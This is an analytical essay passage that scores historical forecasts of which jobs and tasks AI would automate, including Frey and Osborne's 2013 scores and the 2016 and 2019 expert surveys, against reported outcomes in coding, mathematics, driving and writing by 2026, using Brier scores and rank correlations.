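Narayanan's claim about reasoning has held up less well than his argument about selection. In January 2026 he described AI reasoning that could replace human expertise in open-ended domains as "still very much unsolved", and called superhuman AI reasoning a myth. By early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis djbinder published on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is hard to reconcile with calling superhuman reasoning a myth. He could fairly reply that mathematics is a closed domain in the relevant sense, because a computer can check a proof line by line. He had suggested a shortage of such checks as one explanation for AI's limits. An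 AI system can play millions of games of chess and learn at once who won each, but it can't write millions of legal arguments and immediately find out which were good. The results in mathematics fit that explanation, but not his broader suggestion that whatever limits human reasoning limits AI reasoning too.

Narayanan also thinks that people can manage without such forecasts. He argues that new technology spreads slowly and that society can adapt to what already exists. Waymo, for example, began testing driverless cars on public roads more than 15 years before policymakers paid them much attention. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues instead for forecasting from first principles, as in Erdil's comparison with the brain, rather than extrapolating from what current systems can do. Narayanan may well be right about the delay for most of the economy, but the delay is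 much shorter when an AI laboratory automates its own research.

Erdil and Narayanan both accept that machines improve quickly where they have plenty of material to learn from. They disagree about whether the shortage of such material in research can be overcome, which neither evolution nor the four combinations can settle. Erdil thinks money and synthetic data will probably overcome it. Narayanan doubts that anyone can manufacture fast, accurate judgements of whether an argument is good.

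## Occupation scores and expert surveys before language models

The economists' table and Moravec's landscape gave no numerical estimates for particular tasks, so we can't measure exactly how far off they were. Frey and Osborne's 2013 occupation scores and a 2016 survey did provide numbers. In the survey, several hundred machine learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks and a few whole jobs. These later forecasters all knew that computers could learn from data without anyone writing down the rules, but they still placed research among the last kinds of work to be automated.

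### Three bottlenecks

Frey and Osborne started from the 2003 task model and removed its assumption that computers could do only routine work. By 2013 software could already do a fair amount of city driving and handwriting recognition, both of which the 2003 paper had classed as nonroutine. In 2004 Levy and Murnane had written that it was hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for a left turn against oncoming traffic. Six years later Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Its engineers had relied on detailed maps and large amounts of driving data rather than on rules for left turns.

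Frey and Osborne concluded that engineers could already automate almost any task for which they had enough data, unless it ran into one of three bottlenecks. Perception and manipulation covered work such as finding and picking up odd-shaped objects in a cluttered room. Creative intelligence meant producing ideas that are both new and valuable, and social intelligence meant negotiating, persuading and caring for people. In the 2003 formula for output they replaced nonroutine labour with "non-susceptible" labour, the sum of the work in these categories:

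L_NS = L_PM + L_C + L_SI

The 2003 table listed truck driving and legal writing as nonroutine, but Frey and Osborne expected machines to take over both soon. They still expected persuasion to be automated late.

### From 70 labels to 702 scores

Frey and Osborne combined two methods that earlier researchers had used to rank jobs by how easily employers could move them abroad. Some of those researchers had read job descriptions and used their own judgement, which is hard for anyone else to replicate. Others had calculated a ranking from official ratings of each occupation, but this gave some odd results, with lawyers and judges among the easiest jobs to move and data entry clerks among the hardest.

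Together with a group of machine learning researchers, Frey and Osborne read the official task descriptions of 70 occupations they felt confident about classifying. For each one, they asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the work, given enough data. They gave an occupation a 1 only if they thought machines could do every task in it, and otherwise a 0. Thirty-seven occupations got a 1, including taxi drivers, accountants, paralegals and technical writers, and 33 got a 0, including surgeons, lawyers, plumbers and physicists.

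The 70 included no computing occupations, mathematicians, authors or editors, so the scores for those jobs are extrapolations from the group's judgments of other kinds of work.

For the extrapolation they used O\*NET, the successor to the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, and picked nine of its ratings to represent the bottlenecks:

- For perception and manipulation, they used finger dexterity, manual dexterity and how often the job involves cramped spaces.
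- For creative intelligence, they used originality and knowledge of the fine arts.
- For social intelligence, they used social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

Most of the ratings use a scale with examples. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low on the scale, packing oranges quickly is in the middle, and open-heart surgery is high.

They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. It treats each occupation as a point with nine coordinates and fits a smooth function f, which is high near occupations labelled 1 and low near those labelled 0. A standard formula turns f into a probability:

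P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

If f is 0, the probability is 0.5, and if f is −3.1, it is about 0.04. The classifier, a Gaussian process, also returns to 0.5 for occupations unlike any of the labelled ones. A score near 0.5, such as the 0.48 for computer programmers, can therefore mean either that the evidence is mixed or that there is hardly any.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on a random half of the 70 occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times. The average area under the curve (AUC) was 0.894, which means the classifier scores a random occupation labelled 1 above a random occupation labelled 0 about 89% of the time. Guessing would get 50%, and a simpler linear model got 82.7%.

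The AUC of 0.894 measures how well the classifier agreed with its labels, not how well it predicted the future. Frey and Osborne recognised that the labels were uncertain and treated them as noisy measurements of a truth that nobody could observe until machines had taken over the occupation. A classifier can smooth out random mistakes in its labels, but it can't correct a mistake that all the labellers share. If they all overestimated how much originality protects a job from automation, the classifier would have learned to overestimate it too, and the AUC would have been just as high.

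The classifier's scores contradicted some labels. Waiters had a label of 0 but scored 0.94, and surveyors had a label of 1 but scored 0.38. Frey and Osborne wanted the classifier to catch mistaken labels. But the group may have been right about waiters, and the nine ratings may leave out something important about waiting tables.

### What the scores ranked early and late

| Occupation | Probability of automation |
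|---|---|
| Physicians and surgeons | 0.0042 |
| Computer and information research scientists | 0.015 |
| Writers and authors | 0.038 |
| Developers of application software | 0.042 |
| Mathematicians | 0.047 |
| Editors | 0.055 |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 |
| Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 |
| Labourers who move freight and stock by hand | 0.85 |
| Technical writers | 0.89 |
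| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 0.89 |
| Restaurant cooks | 0.96 |

These scores are probabilities that machines could do the whole occupation, with no firm date attached. The paper became famous for its estimate that 47% of American employment was in occupations scoring above 0.7, which Frey and Osborne thought machines could take over in "perhaps a decade or two". They also suggested reading the scores as a rough timeline, so the scores rank occupations by how soon machines could take them over. A first wave of automation would take most jobs in transport, offices and factories. Progress would then slow while engineers worked on dexterity, and a second wave would come only once machines had creative and social intelligence.

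Frey and Osborne's scores are nearly the reverse of Pinker's 1994 forecast. They are high for the kinds of job he had called safe (groundskeepers 0.95, receptionists and restaurant cooks 0.96) and low for the kinds he had thought threatened (financial analysts 0.23, chemical engineers 0.017).

Manual dexterity seems to have protected few people, although it was supposed to be one of the bottlenecks to automation. Occupations with low probabilities of automation had an average dexterity rating of 22, compared with 36 for those with high probabilities. The average originality ratings were 51 for the low group and 32 for the high group. So the ranking mostly separates jobs that require original ideas and dealing with people from jobs that don't, even though the method allowed for the difficulty that Moravec had emphasised.

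In research, junior jobs scored higher than senior ones. Mathematicians got 0.047 and mathematical technicians 0.99, while social science research assistants got 0.65 and most social scientists scored far lower. Law has the same pattern, with lawyers at 0.035 and paralegals at 0.94. Frey and Osborne took this as a sign that their model could distinguish between jobs in the same field, and they expected computers to do the legal research while lawyers became more productive. Scores also differed among writers, with authors at 0.038 and technical writers at 0.89.

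### Two passages that point elsewhere

The text of the paper gives a very different forecast for programming. Frey and Osborne wrote that even software engineers' work might soon be largely open to automation. Software could already find bugs and tune some design choices, and large databases of code could eventually lead to "algorithms that learn how to write programs" from a person's specification. They expected such algorithms to overtake human programmers eventually, much as automatically optimised compilers (the programs that translate code into instructions for the machine) had overtaken hand-written ones. An algorithm could keep a whole program in memory, and it wouldn't have to write code that people could follow.

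In the appendix, developers of application software nevertheless have a 4.2% chance of automation. The gap comes from what the nine ratings measure. Frey and Osborne attributed the low scores of engineers and scientists largely to the creativity their work requires, and O\*NET has a rating for originality. It has no rating for how much material an occupation has produced that a machine could learn from, so the classifier did not take into account what Frey and Osborne knew about code databases. None of the nine ratings measured how easy it is to judge the quality of the work either, although the paper says that computers do best when the criteria for success are quantifiable and easy to evaluate.

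The other passage is about creativity. Frey and Osborne thought machines could produce new things without much difficulty. A drawing program called AARON had already produced thousands of line drawings that galleries exhibited, and other software composed music in the style of particular composers. Following Margaret Boden, who studied creativity and computing, they thought the main obstacle was "stating our creative values sufficiently clearly" for someone to put them in a program. A program that generates jokes, for example, also needs criteria for which ones are funny.

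This is Polanyi's paradox applied to values instead of methods. Frey and Osborne had accepted that a car could learn to turn left without anyone stating the rules, but they assumed that people would have to state what makes a joke good. They did not consider at length that a machine might learn this from examples too, as later happened when developers trained models on people's ratings. They also pointed out that values differ between cultures and change over time, so people would keep disagreeing about whether a machine's work was good, however the machine was programmed.

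### The authors' reappraisal in 2023

GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, prompted Frey and Osborne to revisit their earlier predictions in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They noted that they had rated journalists, scientists and software engineers at low risk of automation, and asked whether they had underestimated how much machines could soon do.

Frey and Osborne changed their view most on social intelligence. In 2013 they had noted that chatbots failed even at conversation in plain text, largely because nobody could give them common sense. They later wrote that if people can do a task remotely, AI can potentially do it too, and they expected telemarketers, travel agents and call centre operators to disappear. They expected in-person work to keep its value because a language model has no body and people build trust by meeting.

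They conceded less on creativity. They accepted that AI could recombine existing ideas, so it might write another Batman plot, but not *The Seventh Seal*. Their example of a real leap was Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal presented as art, which nobody could have reached by analysing impressionist paintings. In a shorter article, *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI* (2023), they asked "for what should you optimise?" when the aim is something genuinely new, unlike in a video game, where a machine can maximise a score.

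That is a more careful version of the 2013 argument about values. It no longer requires anyone to write the values down, since a machine could learn what people have liked from existing work. But past preferences may be a poor guide to work that breaks with them. The argument applies much better to inventing a new field of research than to running the next experiment in an old one. Duchamp is also a demanding standard, because very few working artists or scientists ever do anything comparable.

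Frey and Osborne's forecast for driving moved in the opposite direction. In 2013 they put most transport workers in the first wave of automation and suggested that algorithms might drive more safely than people. In 2023 they expected automation to stay mainly in structured places such as warehouses for the time being, because mistakes in traffic can kill people and a driverless car will meet rare events missing from its training data. By contrast, someone can correct invented references in an essay.

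Frey and Osborne also expected language models to improve only modestly, because the models had already been trained on much of the internet, chips were approaching physical limits, and training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. They wrote that ChatGPT would not replace journalists and coding assistants would not replace coders, though both would help average workers compete with better ones. They allowed for one exception in a footnote. Developers might be able to fix a model's fabrications where there is a clear test of truth, such as searching the web to check that a reference exists, but they thought most work has no such test.

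They concluded that the 2013 bottlenecks would hold for the foreseeable future unless there were major breakthroughs. This condition makes the forecast hard to refute, because if AI did start making discoveries, one could always say that a breakthrough must have happened first.

### What the 2016 survey asked

Frey and Osborne had worked with a small group in Oxford. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues sought a wider view for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) by surveying everyone who had published at the two leading machine learning conferences of 2015. They contacted 1,634 researchers in May and June 2016, and 352 (21%) replied. Those who replied resembled those who didn't in seniority and country of origin, so the response rate is probably not a serious problem.

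Most of the questions were about specific tasks. Each researcher saw four tasks, drawn at random from 32, and estimated when they would become feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for the task in less than a year if it chose to. Each task therefore received few answers, with 27 researchers giving estimates for writing a bestselling novel and 31 for mathematical research.

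The survey asked half the respondents how many years it would take for an event to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and asked the other half how likely the event was within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two groups gave inconsistent forecasts. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account of the results, gives the raw medians for automating the job of AI researcher. Respondents asked for years gave a median of 50 years for a 50% chance, while those asked for probabilities gave a median chance of only 10% within 50 years.

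The wording mattered even more in a separate group of questions about whole occupations. Some respondents estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations cannot logically be later. Yet the combined forecast was 45 years for tasks and 122 years for occupations. People seem to think of far more obstacles when they picture particular jobs. AI Impacts warned readers against comparing dates from the two sets of questions.

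Grace and colleagues combined the answers by fitting a smooth probability curve to each person's three numbers, averaging the curves and reporting the year in which the average reached 50%. They called this year the median, but it isn't the median respondent's answer. Suppose half the respondents are nearly sure that a task will be feasible by 2030, and the other half are nearly sure that it won't be before 2100. The average curve would stay close to 50% from 2030 to 2100, and changing a few answers could move the reported year by decades.

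### The dates beside the scores

The table lists some of the survey's dates, with Frey and Osborne's score for the nearest occupation. A high score means they expected automation early.

| Task or job in the survey | Year of even odds | Nearest occupation and its score |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry like a shop worker | 2022 | Laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 0.71 |
| Translate like a fluent amateur | 2024 | Interpreters and translators, 0.38 |
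| Write simple Python code | 2024 | Computer programmers, 0.48 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | Writers and authors, 0.038 |
| Truck driver | 2027 | Heavy truck drivers, 0.79 |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 2027 | Music directors and composers, 0.015 |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | Retail salespersons, 0.92 |
| Write a bestselling book | 2049 | Writers and authors, 0.038 |
| Surgeon | 2053 | Physicians and surgeons, 0.0042 |
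| Do publishable mathematical research | 2059 | Mathematicians, 0.047 |
| AI researcher | 2096 to 2140 | Computer and information research scientists, 0.015 |

The survey's Python task was to write short, readable code for a basic procedure such as sorting a list, given a definition of a sorted list and some examples. It was the only one of the 32 tasks that required writing a program, so the survey has no forecast for building or maintaining real software. The mathematics task was to prove theorems "routinely and autonomously" at the standard of the top journals, and to come up with the theorems as well.

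The range for AI researchers reflects where respondents had studied as undergraduates. The combined forecast was 80 years for those from Europe, 109 for those from Asia and about 124 for those from North America. The same groups expected surgeons to be automated within 31 to 46 years. All three groups put their own profession decades after surgery. They also put it well after the 45 years in which the survey as a whole expected machines to do every task, which would include AI research. They may have had good reasons, since people know the awkward parts of their own job better than those of other jobs, but that knowledge would also bias forecasts about their own work toward later dates. The contradiction with the 45-year figure suggests that few of them had thought the matter through.

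The fairest comparison with Frey and Osborne uses the four whole jobs, because both sets of estimates then refer to occupations. Truck drivers and retail salespeople come early in both rankings, and surgeons and AI researchers come late. The order within each pair differs, but the numbers are too uncertain for that to mean much.

The two rankings differ on writing, music and translation. Composers have the same very low score as computer scientists, yet the surveyed researchers expected a machine to write a hit song at about the time it could drive a truck. Much of this difference comes from comparing a job with a task, since composers also rehearse with musicians and deal with clients. But that can't be the whole explanation. Frey and Osborne thought creative work was safe because nobody could tell a machine what makes a song good. Most of the researchers apparently didn't see this as a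 lasting obstacle for songs, though they expected novels to take another 22 years. The survey didn't collect their reasons, so we can't tell what they thought a novel needed that a song did not.

The survey also conflicts with Moravec's paradox. Its respondents expected a robot to fold laundry 37 years before a computer could do publishable mathematics.

The survey's respondents agree with Frey and Osborne most clearly in expecting research to be automated late. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both forecasts drew on much the same community's experience of what its programs could do. Machine learning researchers helped produce the labels in 2013 and answered the survey questions in 2016.

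### The follow-up in 2019

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, repeated the survey in late 2019 with 296 researchers who had published at the same two conferences in 2018. They also got usable answers from 49 of the 2016 participants. To make the forecasts easier to check later, they replaced "feasible" with "achieved and made public". That condition is harder to meet, so the predicted dates should have moved later if opinions had stayed the same.

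For 13 of the 18 tasks in both surveys, the forecast dates moved earlier. The forecast for publishable mathematics moved up by about 12 years, and the one for matching the best students in the Putnam, a hard undergraduate mathematics competition, by 29. The forecast for writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. The authors suggested that progress in language processing might explain the change for novels, since researchers had by then seen the first models built on the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

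The 2016 survey's published date for the bestseller was 2049. Zhang and colleagues got 2059 by recalculating the same answers with a different method of averaging. The evidence that opinions shifted between the surveys is mixed. One statistical test across all the tasks found a clear difference, but another did not. People who answered in both years did not generally move towards earlier dates, so part of the change may come from having asked different people.

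The forecast for human-level AI moved only from 2058 to 2060. Researchers had become more optimistic about several tasks, including two in mathematics, but they did not expect AI to do the rest of human work any sooner. A technical error had left some questions out of part of the survey, and the last corrected answers arrived in March 2020, a few months before OpenAI presented GPT-3.

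## How to score the old rankings, and how they did

By the summer of 2026, ten years had passed since Grace and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers, and many of the researchers' forecasts had come due. Scoring a forecast takes four steps, and most of the opportunities for error come before the arithmetic.

### From a forecast to a score

The scorer first defines the task in the forecasters' own words. "Writing" is too vague, because it covers both a history essay and a bestselling novel, which the 2016 respondents expected AI to produce 23 years apart.

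The scorer then decides what counts as done, preferably before looking up what happened. The survey asked when a leading laboratory could build a system to do the task within a year if it chose to. Outsiders see only what laboratories make public, so counting public results makes progress look slower than it was.

The third step is to date the outcome, but records can give the wrong date. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website that tracks problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved", but mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier. Dating the proofs by those changes would therefore overstate how many problems were solved in that period.

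The last step is to score the dates and the order separately. For dated probabilities the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0:

- A forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens, which costs (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- The same forecaster gives 80% to an event that doesn't happen, which costs 0.8² = 0.64, so the average is 0.34.

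Zero is perfect, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. For the order, Spearman's rank correlation compares each task's forecast place with its actual place. If d is the gap between the two places and n is the number of tasks, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)):

- The forecast order is A, B, C, D and the actual order is B, A, C, D, so the squared gaps add up to 2.
- The correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

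A perfect order gives 1 and an exactly reversed one gives −1.

### The 2016 survey after six and a half years

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked all 32 of the survey's tasks in February 2023. He used the median respondent's answers for when each task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Because "feasible" allowed a laboratory a year to build the system, he compared the outcomes with the forecasts for a year before his check, 5.5 years after the survey. He rounded probabilities down, so a task with a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after seven counted as 10%.

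Levermore judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. The respondents had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.19, which rose to 0.21 in Levermore's corrected version after he changed two verdicts. He decided that AI had not beaten the best StarCraft players, and that it could explain its moves in a game. The StarCraft change did not affect the score, because a 50% forecast has a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the milestone is met. The whole increase came from the task of explaining moves, to which the respondents had given a low chance.

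Levermore shuffled the respondents' forecasts among the tasks to test whether they knew which tasks would come early. The shuffled forecasts scored 0.31, much worse than the real ones. Moving every forecast date later by a factor of 1.5 gave a score of 0.26, and moving every date earlier by the same factor gave 0.29. He concluded that the respondents were fairly accurate and had some idea which areas would progress fastest.

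The 0.31 comes from a single random shuffle, and it makes the respondents' ordering look better than it was. Averaged over every possible shuffle of the corrected table, the score is 0.27, and about one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the respondents did. A forecaster who gave every milestone a 28% chance, spreading the expected nine successes evenly, would have scored 0.22. Most of the respondents' success therefore came from expecting about the right number of milestones. Four of the eight milestones they rated at 50% or more had happened, compared with six of the other 24. Their ordering was therefore only slightly informative, although Levermore's rounding may have hidden some of the information.

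Text and code had progressed faster than the respondents expected, and games and robotics more slowly, as Levermore noted. The four tasks rated at 50% that AI had not done were beating the best players at StarCraft and at Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. The six low-rated tasks it had done included writing Python, transcribing speech, answering open-ended questions and explaining moves in a game.

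### Disputed milestones and a worse second survey

Several of these verdicts are arguable. The Python question described a system given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples, but coding models had seen many sorting programs in training. The milestone counts as met if "given" refers to what the user supplies, and probably not if it includes the training data. Respondents also gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best Angry Birds players within six years. It didn't, most likely because no leading laboratory seriously tried, so the task may well have been feasible in the survey's sense.

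The school essay caused the most argument. A reader of Levermore's post had a ChatGPT essay marked by a history teacher, who gave it 5 out of 9. That is a strong pass, but the survey's task required a high grade. Levermore counted the task as unmet, though he thought that GPT-4, released a few weeks later, probably met it. Counting the task as met would raise the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24.

Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, did count the essay and dated it to 2023, exactly the median forecast. He compared dates instead of probabilities and found six forecasts too early and six too late. He called the accuracy "mind-boggling" until he looked at the 2022 repeat of the survey. Nine milestones on the 2022 list came earlier than its respondents expected, and none came later. They expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had already reached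 that standard in 2019. The correlation between their forecast order and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

Alexander suspects that respondents give the same stock answers whatever year they are asked, such as a few years for tasks that sound easy and about fifty for tasks that sound hard. Such answers happened to fit the years after 2016. If he is right, the good result in the first survey was partly luck.

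### The ten-year mark

The median respondent in 2016 gave AI at least even odds of doing 28 of the 32 tasks by mid-2026. The four exceptions were deciphering an unknown language, writing a *New York Times* bestseller, matching the best students in the Putnam competition, and producing publishable mathematics. The respondents who gave dates put even odds on AI producing publishable mathematics within 50 years and matching the best Putnam students within 35. AI has now clearly reached the standard for proving publishable theorems, and a system that can do that can presumably handle an undergraduate competition.

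The mathematics forecast was a bad miss, because a 10% forecast for something that happens gets a Brier penalty of 0.81. By comparison, the eleven milestones that Alexander counted as met by 2023 have a combined penalty of 1.79 at the ten-year mark. A fair Brier score for all 32 tasks isn't possible yet, because successes are much easier to confirm than failures. Laboratories announce when their systems prove a theorem, but nobody announces that they haven't tried a task such as Angry Birds.

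### What AI could do by December 2026

Claude's share of the code that Anthropic merged into its products rose from single digits in February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, according to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026). By September it had passed 90%, and Montoro reports that each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. These figures leave little doubt that Claude has automated writing code, but they don't establish that it has automated software development as a whole, because Anthropic does not disclose in its prospectus how much of Claude's code goes live without people reworking it.

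**Mathematics.** According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own by July 2026. In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Only 21% were counterexamples, so most of the results were general proofs. Each took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, worth roughly $100 to $1,000. On 20 November an Anthropic employee, Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, notes that the big news in mid-2025 had been AI matching the world's best high-school students.

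The survey's mathematics task required the system to come up with the theorems as well as prove them. OpenAI chose the problems for its model, so the evidence is much stronger for proving theorems than for deciding which ones are worth proving.

**Driving.** Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, and to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. In September 2026 it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, a record for the state, but nearly half its miles there now carry no passenger (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). In an independent study of about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (Carscoops,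 2026) singles out Austin as an exception. Waymo's own figure, an 82% reduction, covers only crashes that injured someone (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). The cars drive well where they operate, but human taxi drivers can also work in towns that no company has mapped.

**Writing.** GPT-4 probably wrote school essays to a high standard in 2023. No comparable evidence settles whether AI can write a bestselling novel, whose success also depends on publishers, publicity and luck.

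**Skilled manual work.** Levermore and Alexander both judged in 2023 that no robot could fold laundry as well as a person. Since then, no company has replaced mechanics, plumbers or surgeons with robots nearly as widely as Waymo has replaced drivers. This is weaker evidence than the rest, because a laboratory might be able to build such robots even though no company has deployed them widely.

### Eight tasks in order

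Frey and Osborne's scores and the 2016 survey both cover the eight tasks below, at least roughly. Each column ranks the tasks, where 1 is the earliest and tied tasks share the average of their ranks. Moravec gave no such list, so his column follows the popular reading of his paradox, which puts reasoning early, language in the middle, and seeing and moving late.

| Task | When AI could do it | Actual place | Moravec | Frey and Osborne | 2016 survey |
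|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code | 2021 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Write a good school history essay | 2023 | 2 | 4.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Translate like a fluent amateur | 2023–24 | 3 | 4.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Drive for a living | 2024, in some cities | 4 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2026 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Do AI research | Partly, by 2026 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Fold laundry like a shop worker | Not yet shown | 7.5 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
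| Perform surgery | Not yet shown | 7.5 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| **Rank correlation with the actual order** | | | **0.44** | **0.26** | **0.28** |

All three correlations are positive but weak. With eight tasks, chance alone produces a correlation above 0.74 or below -0.74 about one time in twenty, so these figures can't show that any ranking is better than guessing, or that one is better than another.

They also depend on judgement calls. The date for translation is approximate, but swapping it with driving changes each correlation by less than 0.08. Three other choices matter more:

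| Change to the table | Moravec | Frey and Osborne | 2016 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Date driving from the Phoenix service of 2020 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Count driving as unfinished, like laundry and surgery | 0.71 | −0.07 | 0.20 |
| Assume robots matched people at laundry in 2026 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Use Frey and Osborne's score for software developers, not programmers | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

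Moravec can look like the best forecaster of the three or a poor one, depending on whether a taxi that works only in certain cities counts as automated driving. The choice of tasks matters just as much, as Narayanan's essay for AI as Normal Technology argued about Moravec's paradox. Leaving out laundry, for example, raises the survey's correlation from 0.28 to 0.83. A single correlation from a table like this is therefore weak evidence, and the individual errors are more informative.

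### What was reversed, mistimed or right

Frey and Osborne ranked writing and manual work in the wrong order. They rated writers far less likely to be automated than laundry workers and restaurant cooks, but AI could write a good essay before robots could do either of those jobs. They did better on driving, which they expected to be automated early, and surgery, which they expected to be automated late.

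The 2016 respondents made the same mistake about laundry, but otherwise their main problem was timing. They correctly expected simple code, translation and essays before mathematics, and mathematics before AI research, so their forecast that research would come late was fair as a ranking of desk tasks. But they put publishable mathematics in 2059, about 33 years too late. Their dates for simple code and essays were about three years too late.

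The popular version of Moravec's paradox was right that computers would do mathematics before robots did surgery. It was wrong to place language after mathematical reasoning, since AI handled language before original mathematics.

All eight tasks are nonroutine by the economists' definition, so we can't score their table on the order of the tasks. Its prediction that computers would take over routine work held up well. But it also put forming hypotheses and legal writing in the same late group as cleaning, and AI has since progressed much further on the mental tasks in that group than on the manual ones.

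### The jobs still exist

One objection is that the people who called programming, writing and mathematics safe jobs may have been right, since companies still employ people to do them. Anthropic, for example, still has engineers, since its reported 45-fold increase is a figure per engineer.

The objection is a good one for whole occupations. Frey and Osborne estimated whether machines could do every task in a job, and nobody has demonstrated that for software development, so their 4.2% may still turn out to be a good forecast. But their high estimates do badly by the same standard, because machines can't yet do every task of a taxi driver or a restaurant cook either. If we score all three jobs as not automated so far, the squared error is about 0.002 for the 4.2%, 0.79 for the 89% they gave taxi drivers, and 0.92 for the 96% they gave cooks. Frey and Osborne could reply that their "decade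 or two" runs until 2033.

The objection doesn't help the survey's forecast for mathematics, which was about a task and not about whether anyone still employs mathematicians.

### Scores made with language models in hand

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania, rated jobs again, this time with language models available to examine. They called a task exposed if a model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality, and gave half weight to tasks that would also need additional software. Human raters and GPT-4 both scored the tasks, and the figures here use the human scores.

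Exposure was 82.5% for writers and authors and 82.4% for interpreters and translators. Across occupations, Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure rose most with the importance of programming and writing, and fell with the importance of science and critical thinking. Frey and Osborne's scores were slightly negatively related to exposure after controlling for other measures, including how much of a job robots might do. Going from a score of 0 to 1 was associated with only about four percentage points less exposure, so the old and new ratings were closer to unrelated than to opposite.

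Exposure measures how much AI can help with a task, so a person may still do half of a highly exposed task. The paper also gave no dates. Its emphasis on programming still fits what followed, when Claude went from writing a small part of Anthropic's code to writing nearly all of it in about a year and a half. Its finding about science was soon out of date. ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026) reported that Claude was handling 26% of the work of developing Anthropic's new models, up from almost none in February. People still supervise that work, so AI research is listed as only partly done in the table of eight tasks.

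### Erdil's four predictions

In December 2024 Erdil listed four kinds of work that he expected AI to automate, at least partly, before most others. Two of them have gone largely his way so far:

| Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research | Right for mathematics, partly right for AI research |
| Software engineering | Right |
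| Novels, music and digital art | Unresolved, for lack of an agreed standard |
| Large parts of senior management | Unresolved |

The word "partly" makes the predictions easier to meet, since automating a quarter of AI research at one company is enough. If people could do none of the work, only proving theorems and writing code would count. The contrast Erdil drew has held so far, since mechanics, plumbers and surgeons have seen much less automation than programmers or mathematicians. Developers have evidently overcome the shortage of good data that he saw as the only obstacle in mathematics.

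Erdil was far more cautious about dates than about order. Four months after he published the list, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work. That forecast covers every remote task, including the slowest to be automated, so it could still be right even though AI reached research mathematics within two years of his list.

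## Building a better ranking rule from the errors

Forecasters who agreed on little else misjudged writing and mathematics. Many assumed that a machine needs someone to state the rules of a task, or at least what counts as a good result. Some also gave each occupation a single score, which hid the differences between its tasks. These assumptions were reasonable at the time, and how each one failed suggests something a better ranking rule should measure.

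### Learning from finished work

A language model can learn a task whose rules nobody has stated because its training uses finished work as an answer key. The training program shows the model the start of a text, and the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The program then looks up the token the writer actually used and calculates a penalty:

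penalty = −ln(probability the model gave to the actual token)

If the model gives the right token a 25% chance, the penalty is 1.39. The program then adjusts each of the model's numbers slightly, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. If the model gives the same token a 50% chance next time, the penalty is 0.69. Over a very large body of text, the model can keep lowering its penalty only by learning patterns that help it predict, including ones that no lawyer or programmer could explain.

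A forecaster should therefore ask how much finished work people have left in digital form, rather than whether they can explain how they did it. Programmers, translators and essayists had left an enormous amount by 2020. A shop worker who folds shirts leaves no record of the hand movements involved.

### Learning from people's comparisons

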